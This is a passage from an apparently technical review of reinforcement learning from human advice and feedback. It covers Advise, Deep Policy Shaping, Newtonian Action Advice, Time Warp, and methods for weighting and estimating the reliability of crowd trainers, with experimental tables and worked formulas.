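|---|---|---|
| Several actions may be good | 56% | 44% |
| Only one action is best | 91% | 50% |

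In Advise, the trainer's influence also fades without a preset schedule, whereas action biasing and control sharing both need somebody to decide how fast to withdraw the human model. As the agent gains experience, its curves narrow and its own probabilities move towards 0 and 1. If it later becomes 99 per cent sure of B, those two labels at C = 0.8 raise A's chance to only 14 per cent, even under the stricter rule.

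Advise never adds the "right" and "wrong" labels to the reward or the action values, so the agent can't gain reward by repeating praised actions in a loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore classes Advise as guidance on the policy, separate from methods that add to the reward.

### Simulated teachers in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games, without human trainers. In Pac-Man, the player had to eat two food pellets on a five-by-five grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, the player had to cross a four-by-four grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. The player gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for dying and lost 1 for every step.

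A person marked the best action in every state beforehand, and a program used these answers to simulate a teacher. The teacher commented on the agent's latest action with probability L, and its comment was correct with probability C. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers took 10 points off the reward for all but one of them, to satisfy the rule that each state has a single best action.

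The experiments compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, each added to the same Bayesian Q-learner. Each method was run 500 times for 300 episodes. The scores below are the difference in total reward from the Q-learner alone, as a fraction of the most an agent could earn. A score of zero means the teacher made no difference.

| Teacher | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
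|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| L = 1, C = 1 | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1 | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| L = 1, C = 0.55 | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
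| L = 1, C = 0.55 | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

The published paper is inconsistent about two of these four teachers. In its table, the worst scores, including the −2.87, appear under L = 0.1 and C = 1, a teacher who seldom gives feedback but is always correct. In its text, they belong to a teacher who comments on every action and is barely better than chance. The text is probably right, and the table above follows it. In a separate test with L = 1 and C = 0.55, action biasing in Pac-Man did best when the researchers set the value of feedback to zero and fell far below the unadvised agent when they set it high. That result fits a score of −0.33 for this teacher much better than a score of 0.16.

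Advise had the highest score in six of the eight comparisons. It lost most clearly in Pac-Man with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, where action biasing gained about twice as much and reward shaping was also slightly ahead. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing gives the trainer too much influence, but that feedback here was frequent enough for the extra influence to help. In Frogger with C = 0.55, action biasing was ahead by less than the spread between runs. Advise could do little more than avoid harm with that trainer, since the labels contained almost no information. Control sharing had no protection against such labels and did badly.

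The comparison favoured Advise in one respect, because it received the true value of C in every condition, while the researchers tuned the other three methods only for the perfect teacher. They argue that knowing C wouldn't have told them how to set these methods, because the best settings also depend on the game. A larger version of Frogger supports this. On a six-by-six grid with four cars and 33,360 states, with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, Advise still learned faster than the unadvised agent over 50,000 episodes. The other three methods made almost no difference, because the influence of the human advice faded on a schedule that suited the small game.

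With reward shaping, the agent also got stuck in the kinds of loops that earlier sections described. In Frogger the agent could circle endlessly if a label was worth more than 1 point, so the researchers kept it at 1. In Pac-Man it stepped back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came close enough to drive it away.

These teachers gave a lot of feedback. With L = 1, the agent received a label for every move of 300 games, and even the teacher who commented least labelled one move in ten. In the reviews published by NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Policy Shaping*, one reviewer wanted a test with comments on fewer than 1 per cent of moves. Another thought the gains were too small for so much information, and pointed out that a teacher who knew the best move everywhere could give demonstrations for the agent to start from. Griffith and colleagues answered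 that people often find it easier to criticise play than to demonstrate it perfectly, and may not know what to do in every state.

### Twenty-six volunteers

Two years later, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried the method with people (*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, 2015). They recruited 26 volunteers from their campus community and expected them to give useful labels, though less useful than a simulated teacher's.

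Each volunteer first played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised judging a recorded game. The volunteer then watched two five-minute videos of play on different boards, pressing one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". The researchers had made the videos by playing the game themselves, sometimes winning and sometimes dying. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move to give the volunteer time to judge it.

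A Q-learning agent then learned over 1,000 games with each volunteer's labels, which stayed fixed. Cederborg and colleagues used the version of Advise that allows several good actions, and set C to 0.7 for every volunteer. After each game they calculated the agent's expected score if it always took its preferred action, then averaged these scores over all 1,000 games. Q-learning always solved both boards eventually, so a higher average means that the agent learned to solve them sooner.

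| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Volunteers, told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| Volunteers, told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Board 1 was for practice. When the volunteers had no instructions about silence, their labels added 36 points on one of the other two boards and 59 on the other, while labels from the simulated teacher, which was supposed to be the ideal, added 18 on each.

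This happened because the simulated teacher had learned one policy that always won, and it labelled any departure from that policy "bad", including some moves that belonged to other winning routes. It was still useful, since it never recommended walking into the ghost and it gave the correct label when there was only one way to escape. The volunteers recognised several ways of winning and didn't discourage the agent from trying them. A simulated teacher that approved every winning move might have matched or beaten the volunteers, but Cederborg and colleagues didn't test one.

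The differences between people and program are large compared with the reported margins of error, which are at most about 5 points for either. But those margins come from treating 780 learning runs as separate samples, when there were 30 runs for each of only 26 people. They show how precisely the researchers measured these volunteers' labels, and margins meant to cover other people would be wider.

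The videos made the comparison fair, because every volunteer and the simulated teacher judged the same moves. They also removed much of what makes live training difficult. The videos paused after each move, so nobody had to keep up with a moving agent. Because the agent hadn't started to learn, the volunteers also couldn't concentrate on its current mistakes or become harsher as it improved. The count of 1,000 games doesn't include the time people spent watching videos.

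### What silence means

The volunteers said nothing about 30 per cent of the moves on average. Like TAMER, the basic version of Advise ignores such moves. Cederborg and colleagues tried two ways of getting information from them.

One was to change the instructions. After judging the two videos, each volunteer judged them again, mirrored to look like new games. Thirteen were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, so they should press "bad" whenever it could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure it had taken the best action. The other thirteen were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better, so they should press "correct" for reasonably good moves and "bad" only for serious mistakes.

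The first set of instructions removed most of the advantage over the simulated teacher, while the second made little difference. Perhaps people who heard the first set became too critical. If they pressed "bad" for every move that was less than ideal, they would have discouraged workable routes, as the simulated teacher did. Their scores of 447 and 371 are very close to its 444 and 372. The formula makes such criticism harmful. In the version that allows several good actions, criticism can push an action's weight almost to zero, while praise can at most double it relative to an action with no labels, since the probability can only rise from 0.5 to 1.

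The researchers also changed how the agent interpreted silence, using labels that people had given before hearing any instructions about it. The agent learned faster when it counted silence as "good" than when it counted silence as "bad", even with labels from volunteers who had heard that silence would mean "bad".

A control test suggests that treating silence as approval can help even when the volunteer doesn't mean it that way. Without consulting anyone, Cederborg and colleagues labeled every move in the videos "good" in one set of labels and "bad" in another. The "good" set worked significantly better. The videos showed people playing, and people play far better than an agent moving at random, which almost always dies. Treating silence as approval therefore encourages the agent to copy decent play. The result might be different with videos of a clumsy beginner.

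### When the assumptions fail

Advise needs a value for C, which nobody knows in advance for a real person. Griffith and colleagues tried wrong values with a simulated teacher whose true consistency was 0.8. When the agent assumed 0.55, it learned about as slowly as with no teacher, because it hardly used the labels. When it assumed 1.0, it learned faster than with the true value. This is probably because the agent saw the same states many times, so the correct labels soon outnumbered the mistakes and trusting them more did no harm. When feedback is rare, the correct labels may not outnumber the mistakes, and Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can then lead to a worse policy. They recommend overestimating it only slightly.

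This advice doesn't extend to trainers who are often wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) fixed the assumed value of C at 0.8 while varying the true one, and found severe damage to learning in small Pac-Man. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) found the same in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, with true values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Below 0.5, most of the labels are false, so collecting more of them makes learning worse. But if the agent knows that C is 0.2, the formula reverses every label, and the trainer is as useful as one with C = 0.8. In both papers, the agent therefore estimates C as it learns.

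The formula also assumes that a trainer's mistakes are independent. Simulated teachers make mistakes in exactly this way, so tests with them can't show what happens when the assumption fails. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges a move once is more likely to misjudge it again. If a trainer with C = 0.8 wrongly approves the same move ten times because of one mistaken belief, the formula still counts the approvals as ten separate pieces of evidence and puts the odds that the move is good at about a million to one.

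People can also change their labels on purpose. A NIPS reviewer gave the example of teaching a rat to pull a chain. The trainer rewards it first for going near the chain, later only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Praise for the early steps stays in Advise's count after the trainer has moved on. Griffith and colleagues replied that this praise would lead the agent to explore the right area, and that its own action values should take over once the praise stops. That is plausible as long as there is a task reward to correct the trainer. But MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with the virtual dog suggests the problem may be common.

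Late labels are another regular mistake. The simulated teachers always commented on the correct move, and the pauses in the 2015 videos helped people do the same. The reviewer thought that Advise might handle delay better than competing methods because it allows for some wrong labels. However, if a trainer always reacts one move late, the "wrong" intended for a blunder is applied to the agent's next move. If that is usually the same recovery move, the errors will add up instead of cancelling out. Griffith and colleagues left the problem for later work.

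The assumption of a single best action is less of a problem if the trainer calls every good action "right". If a person calls two actions "right" twice each, both get the same extra weight, and the agent will favour both over the rest. Griffith and colleagues made this point to the reviewers, adding that learning would be slower. The assumption does harm when the trainer knows only one good action and calls the others "wrong", as the simulated teacher did in the 2015 study.

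### Deep Policy Shaping

Advise counts labels separately for every action in every state. This works on a small grid, where the agent returns to the same states again and again. A robot arm may never be in exactly the same position twice, so nearly every count would stay at zero, and the estimated probability that an action is good would stay at 0.5. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the counts with a neural network. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, takes the current state as input and estimates the probability that each action is good. As in Advise, the agent multiplies these estimates by the learner's own action probabilities, which here come from a deep Q-learning network.

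The consistency C now enters through the error that the network learns to reduce. After a label of "right", the error is

$$-\log\,[\,yC + (1-y)(1-C)\,]$$

and after "wrong", C and 1 − C change places. The expression in brackets is the probability that the trainer would have said "right", given the network's current estimate. With C = 1 it is simply y, and a network that was sure the action was bad would face an infinite error. With C = 0.75 the same network faces an error of only 1.39 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.29 if it had been sure the action was good. A few false labels therefore can't force a large change.

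The network can still memorize false labels, so Wei and colleagues limit its influence by confining its estimates to a band around 0.5, which they narrow as training goes on. This brings back the kind of fading schedule that Advise had removed, along with a setting that someone has to choose.

They tested the method on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that has to touch a target. The agent could turn either joint in either direction or do nothing, and it earned a reward of 1 whenever the tip was very close to the target. The simulated teacher was a network that had already learned the task. It labelled an action good if the action's value was within 2.5 per cent of the best action's value, so several actions could count as good in the same state. It gave feedback every 10 steps and stopped after 10,000 steps.

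Wei and colleagues compared the areas under the learning curves with that of deep Q-learning alone, and did the same for DQN-TAMER. Because tuning would take too much of people's time, they ran each method with 100 randomly chosen settings and averaged the results. They also picked the best of ten settings for each method and ran it ten times.

| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping, average setting | DQN-TAMER, average setting | Deep Policy Shaping, best of ten | DQN-TAMER, best of ten |
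|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +5% | +35% | +25% |
| 75% | +4% | +1% | +15% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% | +6% | +11% |

With average settings, only the 16 per cent gain from perfect labels and the 6 per cent loss for DQN-TAMER were statistically significant. Deep Policy Shaping clearly helps when the teacher is always correct, and it seems to hurt performance less than DQN-TAMER when the teacher is correct 60 per cent of the time. The results for the best settings are harder to trust, because DQN-TAMER's gain rises from 1 to 11 per cent as the labels get worse. This is hard to explain unless picking the best of ten settings made the results depend heavily on luck.

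Deep Policy Shaping also received the true value of C in every run, an advantage it wouldn't have with a human trainer. In a shorter account of the work, *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces* (2021), Wei and colleagues list tests with a wrong value of C as future work. They hadn't yet tried the method with human trainers either.

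## Newtonian Action Advice: telling the agent what to do

TAMER, COACH and Advise all need the agent to act before the trainer can comment. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) built an agent that takes instructions about what to do next. When the trainer says "right", the agent moves right for several steps, then goes back to choosing its own actions. They compare the instruction to a gentle push on a child wearing roller skates, who rolls until friction stops her.

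Krening and Feigh wanted to make training less frustrating as well as faster. A person who gets frustrated with an agent will probably stop training it, a problem that doesn't arise with simulated teachers.

### From one word to several moves

The agent uses the same Bayesian Q-learning as Advise, and adds a table that holds at most one instruction for each state. At every time step it does the following:

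1. It listens for an instruction. If it hears one, it enters it in the table for the current state, replacing any older entry, and starts a count.
2. Until it has followed the new instruction S times, it keeps repeating it. Any state on the way that has no entry gets the same instruction.
3. Once the count reaches S, the push is over. The agent then looks up each state it comes to. If the table has an entry, the agent obeys it. Otherwise the Q-learner chooses.
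4. It collects the task reward and updates its action values, whichever way it chose the move.

On the five-by-five grid from the start of this report, with S = 4, a trainer could say "right" at the start and "up" in the bottom right corner. The agent would reach the goal in eight moves and have an entry for all eight squares on the route, so it would repeat the route in the next episode without help.

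S is the "friction" setting, and a larger S means less friction. Krening and Feigh calculate it from the time that one instruction should last, Δt, and the number of steps the agent takes per second, U:

$$S = \Delta t \times U$$

The suggested starting duration for each instruction is 2 to 8 seconds. If an agent takes two steps per second and follows each instruction for 2.5 seconds, then S, the number of steps per instruction, is 5. An instruction that lasts less than half a second is too short for the trainer to notice its effect.

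In every state with an entry, the agent follows the trainer's instruction until the trainer replaces it, even if the task reward shows that the instruction is bad. With action biasing and Advise, the agent's own experience eventually outweighs the trainer's advice. Krening and Feigh chose this design because they had found that people get more frustrated when an agent follows advice only some of the time. A trainer may also want the task done in a particular way, even if another way earns slightly more reward. A bad instruction can limit the agent permanently if nobody notices it, but the trainer can correct it with one word, whereas in Advise new labels have to outnumber the old ones.

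### Simulated advice in Radiation World

Krening and Feigh tested the method in Radiation World, a game in which the agent has to find an injured person and bring him to the exit while avoiding a radiation leak. They began with a simulated teacher that had an instruction for every square, and set S = 1 so that each instruction covered only one step. At each step the agent checked for advice with a probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent. The advised agent reached a high level of performance in far fewer episodes than the unadvised Q-learner, and more frequent advice brought more reward.

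Even the 20 per cent condition involved a lot of advice, because the agent stores every instruction. After the agent has visited a square ten times, the chance that it has received an instruction there is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.

With S = 5, the agent needed only two instructions, "down" and "right", to finish in 10 steps with a reward of 102 in every episode, including the first. That route passes next to the radiation. Four instructions took the agent along a safer 12-step route, for a reward of 100. In both cases the teacher had supplied the whole solution, so the agent had little left to learn.

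Longer pushes worked less well when the teacher gave advice at random. With advice 20 per cent of the time, the agent with S = 5 started ahead of the one with S = 1 but finished behind it. Sometimes a push carried the agent into a wall, and the instruction to walk into the wall was saved in the table. The agent then kept hitting the wall on later visits until the teacher happened to give an instruction for that square. A person watching would have stepped in much sooner. Krening and Feigh point out that they might have rejected long pushes if they had relied on the simulation alone.

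They also compared their agent with Advise, which they call Policy Shaping. The same simulated teacher now said "right" if the agent had made the recommended move and "wrong" otherwise. Policy Shaping, when given feedback 98 per cent of the time, learned more slowly than the Newtonian agent did when given advice 20 per cent of the time. However, the test suited an agent that always obeys, because the teacher made no deliberate mistakes.

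### Twenty-four people train both agents

In the human experiment, 24 people aged 18 to 62 trained both agents by voice, some starting with one and some with the other. None was an expert in machine learning, and they included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran (Krening, 2018, an earlier version of *Newtonian Action Advice*). Participants used only the words "up", "down", "left" and "right" with the Newtonian agent. With Policy Shaping, they could praise or criticise in their own words, and software classified each remark as positive or negative. They stopped when the agent did what they wanted or when they no longer wanted to continue.

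The Newtonian agent took less time to train (p = 0.0008), earned more reward on average (p < 0.001) and finished episodes in fewer steps (p = 0.004). The number of instructions or remarks didn't differ significantly (p = 0.26). People found the Newtonian agent less frustrating (p = 0.0046) and more intelligent. They also thought it responded faster, made clearer use of their input and came closer to doing the task as they had intended.

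Krening and Feigh found that people were frustrated by feeling powerless, by agent choices that made no sense to them, by complicated instructions and by slow reactions. The participants didn't mention training time or reward.

The experiment compares two complete systems, so it can't show how much of the difference came from using suggestions instead of judgements, because the Newtonian agent also carried each instruction forward and obeyed at once. The software that classified the remarks had learned from film reviews and may have misread some of them, which would have slowed learning and annoyed the trainer. The human experiment also didn't include an unadvised agent, so it doesn't measure how much people sped up learning.

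The Mountain Car trial described earlier better isolates the effect of the kind of advice, because both groups of students pressed one of two keys. Students who recommended actions made most of their mistakes near the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes, while students who judged actions made mistakes all over the track, with no obvious pattern. About two-thirds of the judgements were positive. Each approval added 1 to the reward and each step subtracted 1, so an approved step had a net reward of zero, which weakened the agent's incentive to finish.

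Bignold and colleagues also conclude that people who recommend actions are willing to help for longer. They base this on the number of steps on which people gave advice. However, most people in both groups said they were happy with the time they had spent, and the groups didn't differ significantly. Each person trained the agent for only one episode and gave advice on about nine steps on average, so the trial provides little evidence about whether people would keep going through a long session.

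The trial also didn't compare learning speed. Griffith and colleagues compared different ways of using the same "right" and "wrong" labels, so their study doesn't show that agents learn faster from suggestions, as Bignold and colleagues believed it did.

### Choosing when to give advice

No trainer can suggest every move in a long training run, so it matters which moves get advice. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied this with programs as both teachers and learners. The teacher had mastered the task but could give only a fixed number of suggestions. In Pac-Man it had 1,000, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and in Mountain Car it had 100. They compared four ways of using them:

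- **Early advising** gives advice at every step until the suggestions run out.
- **Importance advising** saves them for states where the choice of action matters.
- **Mistake correcting** adds a second condition. The learner announces its next move, and the teacher speaks only if the move is wrong.
- **Predictive advising** replaces the announcement with a guess, based on what the learner did in the previous episode.

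The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst action values, according to the teacher:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If the available moves are worth 100, 98 and 97, the gap is only 3 and advice would be wasted. If one move is worth 100 and another is worth 0 because it leads to a ghost, the gap is 100.

Torrey and Taylor compared the areas under the learning curves. In Pac-Man, one type of learner could eventually reach about 3,800 points per game. Early advice did not significantly help this learner, importance advising did, and mistake correcting helped most. The best mistake-correcting teacher spread its 1,000 suggestions over about 100 games. A simpler learner, which could reach only about 2,600 points, benefited greatly even from early advice. Its best teachers used most of their suggestions in the first ten games.

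Predictive advising worked well in Pac-Man, where the teacher usually guessed the learner's move correctly about 80 per cent of the time. In Mountain Car the teacher was right only about half the time, and predictive advising lost its advantage. Teachers of the weaker type could speed up learners of the stronger type by correcting their mistakes, and those learners went on to outperform their teachers. This is encouraging for non-experts, who may not play well themselves.

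### Time Warp: freezing and rewinding the game

A person can't calculate the gap between action values but can often see that the agent is in danger. In a fast game, though, the moment passes before they can press a key. TAMER and COACH deal with slow reactions by spreading a judgement over recent actions. *Let's Do the Time Warp Again* (Burn, Crabbe and Hwa, 2021) instead lets the trainer stop the game and rewind it.

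The Time Warp system pauses training when the trainer gives a signal. The trainer can then step back through up to 50 recent states, choose one and take control from there. The system restores both the game and the agent's weights to that point, which undoes whatever the agent learned afterwards. The trainer plays with the arrow keys, and the agent learns from these moves with ordinary Q-learning updates. This is similar to the takeovers used with robots, except that the trainer can return to a moment before the mistake.

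Burn and colleagues tested Time Warp on the game Frogger with 49 college students, most of whom knew nothing about reinforcement learning. Each had at most 10 minutes and 5,000 moves, and doing nothing while in control counted as a move. After each student finished, 30 copies of the agent continued to train alone.

These agents eventually averaged 40.96 points per episode, 55 per cent more than the 26.38 averaged by agents that had no help. Agents trained by three kinds of computer teacher, two of them taken from Torrey and Taylor, averaged between 41.78 and 44.80, so the students taught almost as well as programs that had already mastered the game. The 10 minutes don't include the thousands of episodes that the agents then played by themselves.

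Burn and colleagues didn't test a version without rewinding, so it's unclear how much the rewinding contributed. Most students gave their advice early, using up their moves within the first 100 episodes, even though the system allowed them to wait for important moments.

Burn and colleagues also divided the students into "good" and "bad" teachers according to how well their agents played at the end of the human session. The bad teachers' agents later overtook the good teachers' agents, with a final average of 42.22 against 39.27 (p = 0.006). Perhaps the bad teachers had shown their agents more of the game, while the good ones had concentrated on scoring. The gap is small, but it's a reason not to judge advice by how well the agent plays when the trainer leaves.

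### Choosing when to listen

An agent can also decide for itself when to take advice. Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, built such an agent for a copy of Minecraft, where it had to find an object in a maze using only the picture on the screen. Before each move, the agent makes up to three checks.

An exploration check first decides whether to move at random. The agent always does so for the first 600 episodes, and the probability then falls to 1 per cent by episode 2,000. If it doesn't move at random, a confidence check decides whether to consider advice, with probability

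$$p_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{1-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(l/l_{\max})}$$

where l is the current prediction error of the agent's network and l_max is the largest error so far. When the error is at its largest, this probability is 1. When the error has fallen to a hundredth of that, the probability is still 0.30. Finally, a consensus check makes the agent less likely to listen if the advice has often disagreed with the network's own choice.

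With a simulated teacher that was always right, the agent learned a difficult maze faster and much more reliably than one without advice. On an easy maze, the advice made no difference. When the teacher was right only 50 per cent of the time, the agent did about as well as it would have alone.

The confidence check produced most of the benefit. The consensus check slightly slowed learning when the teacher was always right, probably because the choices of a network that hasn't learned much often differ from good advice. With inaccurate teachers, Lin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the consensus check helped. They tested only simulated teachers, which made mistakes at random and sometimes repeatedly told the agent to walk into a wall. People's mistakes are usually less absurd but may be more consistent.

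### Advice with stated uncertainty

The adviser can say how sure they are of a suggestion, instead of leaving the agent to work out how far to trust it. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) argues that a single probability is not enough for this, because 0.5 could mean that the adviser has good evidence for even odds or that the adviser has no idea. It therefore divides an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1.

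Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, apply this to a frozen lake, a grid with holes that end the episode. The adviser rates some of the squares before training begins, and the method adjusts the probability p of each move that leads to a rated square. Their formula for combining the two has several parts, but the agent's starting probabilities carry no uncertainty, so it simplifies to

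$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-d}{1-b}$$

Suppose a move has a probability of 0.25, and the adviser thinks the square it leads to is good, with an uncertainty of 0.5. Then b = 0.5 and d = 0, so the odds double from 1:3 to 2:3 and p′ = 0.4. The agent then rescales the four moves so that their probabilities add up to 1. With an uncertainty of 0.25, the odds would quadruple. In the stricter version of Advise, a single "right" from a trainer who is correct 80 per cent of the time also quadruples the odds.

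In this formula, "I don't know" (u = 1) and "fifty-fifty" (b = d = 0.5) both leave the odds unchanged, so the distinction that motivated the method has no effect in that case.

The test ran for 10,000 episodes on a lake of 144 squares, and the agent earned 1 point each time it reached the goal. Without advice, it averaged 698 points.

| Stated uncertainty | Points with advice on 10% of squares | Points with advice on 5% of squares |
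|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Advice on about 14 squares could raise the agent's success rate from 7 to 98 per cent. At an uncertainty of 0.6 or more, the differences from the unadvised agent were no longer statistically significant.

However, the adviser was one of the researchers and could see the whole map. The researchers set the uncertainty levels artificially, so the table mostly shows what happens when an agent uses good advice less. It doesn't show whether stating uncertainty protects an agent from bad advice, which is what would matter with a non-expert.

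### From hints to whole sentences

In some recent systems, the trainer doesn't have to specify an exact action. *CueLearner* uses a few hundred hints, such as "more to the left", to train a model of the trainer. The model then corrects the agent's actions in every second episode, so the trainer doesn't have to stay. In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 hints from a simulated teacher cut the training steps needed by about a third. Right-or-wrong feedback needed five times as many labels for the same gain. The researchers themselves gave 500 hints for a four-legged robot in under 40 minutes, which shows that the amount of work is manageable but not that non-experts can do it.

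Other systems use language differently. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), language models turn a written description of the desired behaviour into rewards before training, and people judge videos of the result. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines language with physical corrections. It tested non-experts on a simulated car with a steering wheel because controlling a robot arm takes too long to learn.

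*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) tested written advice from ordinary players. The study recruited 122 people online to play small video games whose rules they had to discover, and kept the results of 120. After each game, the players wrote a message to help someone who had never played it. A computer learner then received one of these messages per game.

This learner is not a Q-learner. It keeps 20 possible versions of the game's rules, compares them with what it has seen and read, and plans its moves using the most likely one. With T for a set of rules, E for the learner's experience and L for the message, the comparison uses

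$$P(T \mid E,L) \propto P(E \mid T)\,P(L \mid T)\,P(T)$$

A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that someone who believed the rules T would have written the message L. Someone who thinks yellow objects are deadly is more likely to write "Avoid yellow at all cost!", so that message makes the rule more probable.

The messages cut the median number of attempts the learner needed from 2.5 to 1.25. On a scale from 0 to 1, the area under its learning curve rose by only 0.04 (p = 0.033), compared with 0.12 for human players who read such messages. Much of the learner's speed came from planning with explicit rules, since it was already fast without advice, while a deep Q-learning agent couldn't finish a single level in 10 lives.

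About 11 per cent of the messages contained mistakes. In one game, a message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. Both the person and the computer learner who received it avoided green blocks completely for the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times on average. Colas and colleagues suggest that future learners should judge how reliable advice is and combine messages from several people.

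## Crowd workers in Pac-Man and the pooling of unreliable trainers

One mistaken adviser can mislead an agent for several episodes, as happened with the false warning about green blocks. Asking several people and combining their answers might prevent this. Online marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk make it cheap to recruit people, but the workers are strangers and some will be careless.

De la Cruz, Peng and colleagues (2015) found in *Generating Real-Time Crowd Advice to Improve Reinforcement Learning Agents* that crowd workers can at least give relevant advice on the game Pac-Man. Online workers spotted poor moves and named better ones, both while the game was running and afterwards. Live advice can help an agent straight away, but the worker has to keep up with the game. A worker who reviews the game later has more time to think, but by then the agent may have repeated the mistake many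 times.

Despite the title, de la Cruz and colleagues claim only that this advice could improve learning. Their study gives evidence about what workers can do, but no figure for how much faster an agent would learn. The idea later appeared in research software. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (Taylor, Nissen and colleagues, 2021) introduced HIPPO Gym, a free platform for running experiments with human trainers over the internet. Participants can mark an agent's mistakes with mouse clicks.

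### Fast answers and accurate answers

Walter Lasecki, one of the Pac-Man researchers, later worked on *Bolt* (Lundgard, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which reports exact figures for a similar game. Mechanical Turk workers played Lightning Dodger, in which a player on a four-by-four grid has to dodge lightning. The workers' answers controlled the player directly, so no agent was learning, but the task is much like suggesting moves to a learning agent.

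Workers chose a safe move 65 per cent of the time when they had half a second to answer, and 81 per cent when they had two seconds. Bolt gives them more time by asking in advance. It works out which boards the player could reach in the next few seconds, shows them to the workers and stores their answers. If one of those boards comes up, Bolt retrieves the answer in about 2 milliseconds. This requires a program that can predict the possible boards and a game small enough for the workers to cover them. Lundgard and colleagues estimate that 65 workers could handle more than 500 boards in 4 seconds for about $3.

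In a live test, 50 workers played in ten groups of five. Individual answers were right 75 per cent of the time, and the most common answer to each board was right 81 per cent of the time. Taking the slowest answer worked equally well, but taking the fastest lowered accuracy to about 61 per cent, so a system that acts on the first reply it receives will tend to get careless advice.

### From votes to weights

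Majority voting gives every trainer the same influence. If some trainers are known to be better than others, the agent can do better by weighting their answers. In the stricter version of Advise, each "right" from a trainer with consistency C multiplies an action's weight by C/(1 − C). Yamagata and colleagues extend this to a group by multiplying together the factors from all the trainers:

$$\pi_F(a) \propto \prod_n \left(\frac{C_n}{1-C_n}\right)^{D_{n,a}}$$

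Here C_n is the consistency of trainer n, and D_{n,a} is that trainer's number of "rights" minus "wrongs" for action a.

Suppose Pac-Man can go left or right. One trainer, who is correct 90 per cent of the time, approves of left, and two others, who are each correct 60 per cent of the time, approve of right. A majority vote would send Pac-Man right, but in the formula left has a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, while right has a weight of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The probability that left is better is therefore 9/11.25, or 80 per cent. It would take six of the weaker trainers to outweigh the better one.

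If the agent had assumed a consistency of 0.8 for all three trainers, right would have had a weight of 16 and left a weight of 4, giving right 80 per cent of the total weight. When every trainer has the same C above 0.5, only the totals matter, and the formula chooses the same action as a vote.

If a fourth trainer also approves of right but is only guessing, C is 0.5, the factor is 1 and the probabilities stay the same. If that trainer is correct only 20 per cent of the time, the factor is 0.25, so their approval of right raises the probability of left to 94 per cent.

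### Estimating reliability during training

The agent doesn't know these consistencies in advance. A standard solution, which goes back to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979, is to estimate the true answers and each person's error rate together. Yamagata and colleagues use the same mathematical technique, called expectation-maximisation, but they check each trainer against what the agent has learned from the task reward. For one trainer's labels on one action, the agent does the following:

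1. It starts with C = 0.5, which means that the labels carry no information.
2. It calculates P, the probability that the action is the best one, from its own policy and the trainer's labels at the current value of C.
3. It sets C to the share of labels that it would expect to be correct, given P.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until C stops changing or it reaches a fixed limit.

With h⁺ for the number of "rights" and h⁻ for the number of "wrongs", the third step is

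$$C = \frac{P\,h^+ + (1-P)\,h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

Suppose there are two actions, and the agent's own experience gives the first a 70 per cent chance of being best. A trainer has called that action "right" three times and "wrong" once. On the first pass P is 0.7, so C becomes (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1)/4 = 0.6. The labels now affect P, raising it to 0.84, which in turn raises C to 0.67. After a few more passes, C settles at about 0.72.

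If the agent had initially given the action only a 30 per cent chance of being best, the same labels would have produced a C of 0.28, and the agent would have treated this trainer's praise as criticism. An agent that is wrong about the task can therefore misjudge a good trainer.

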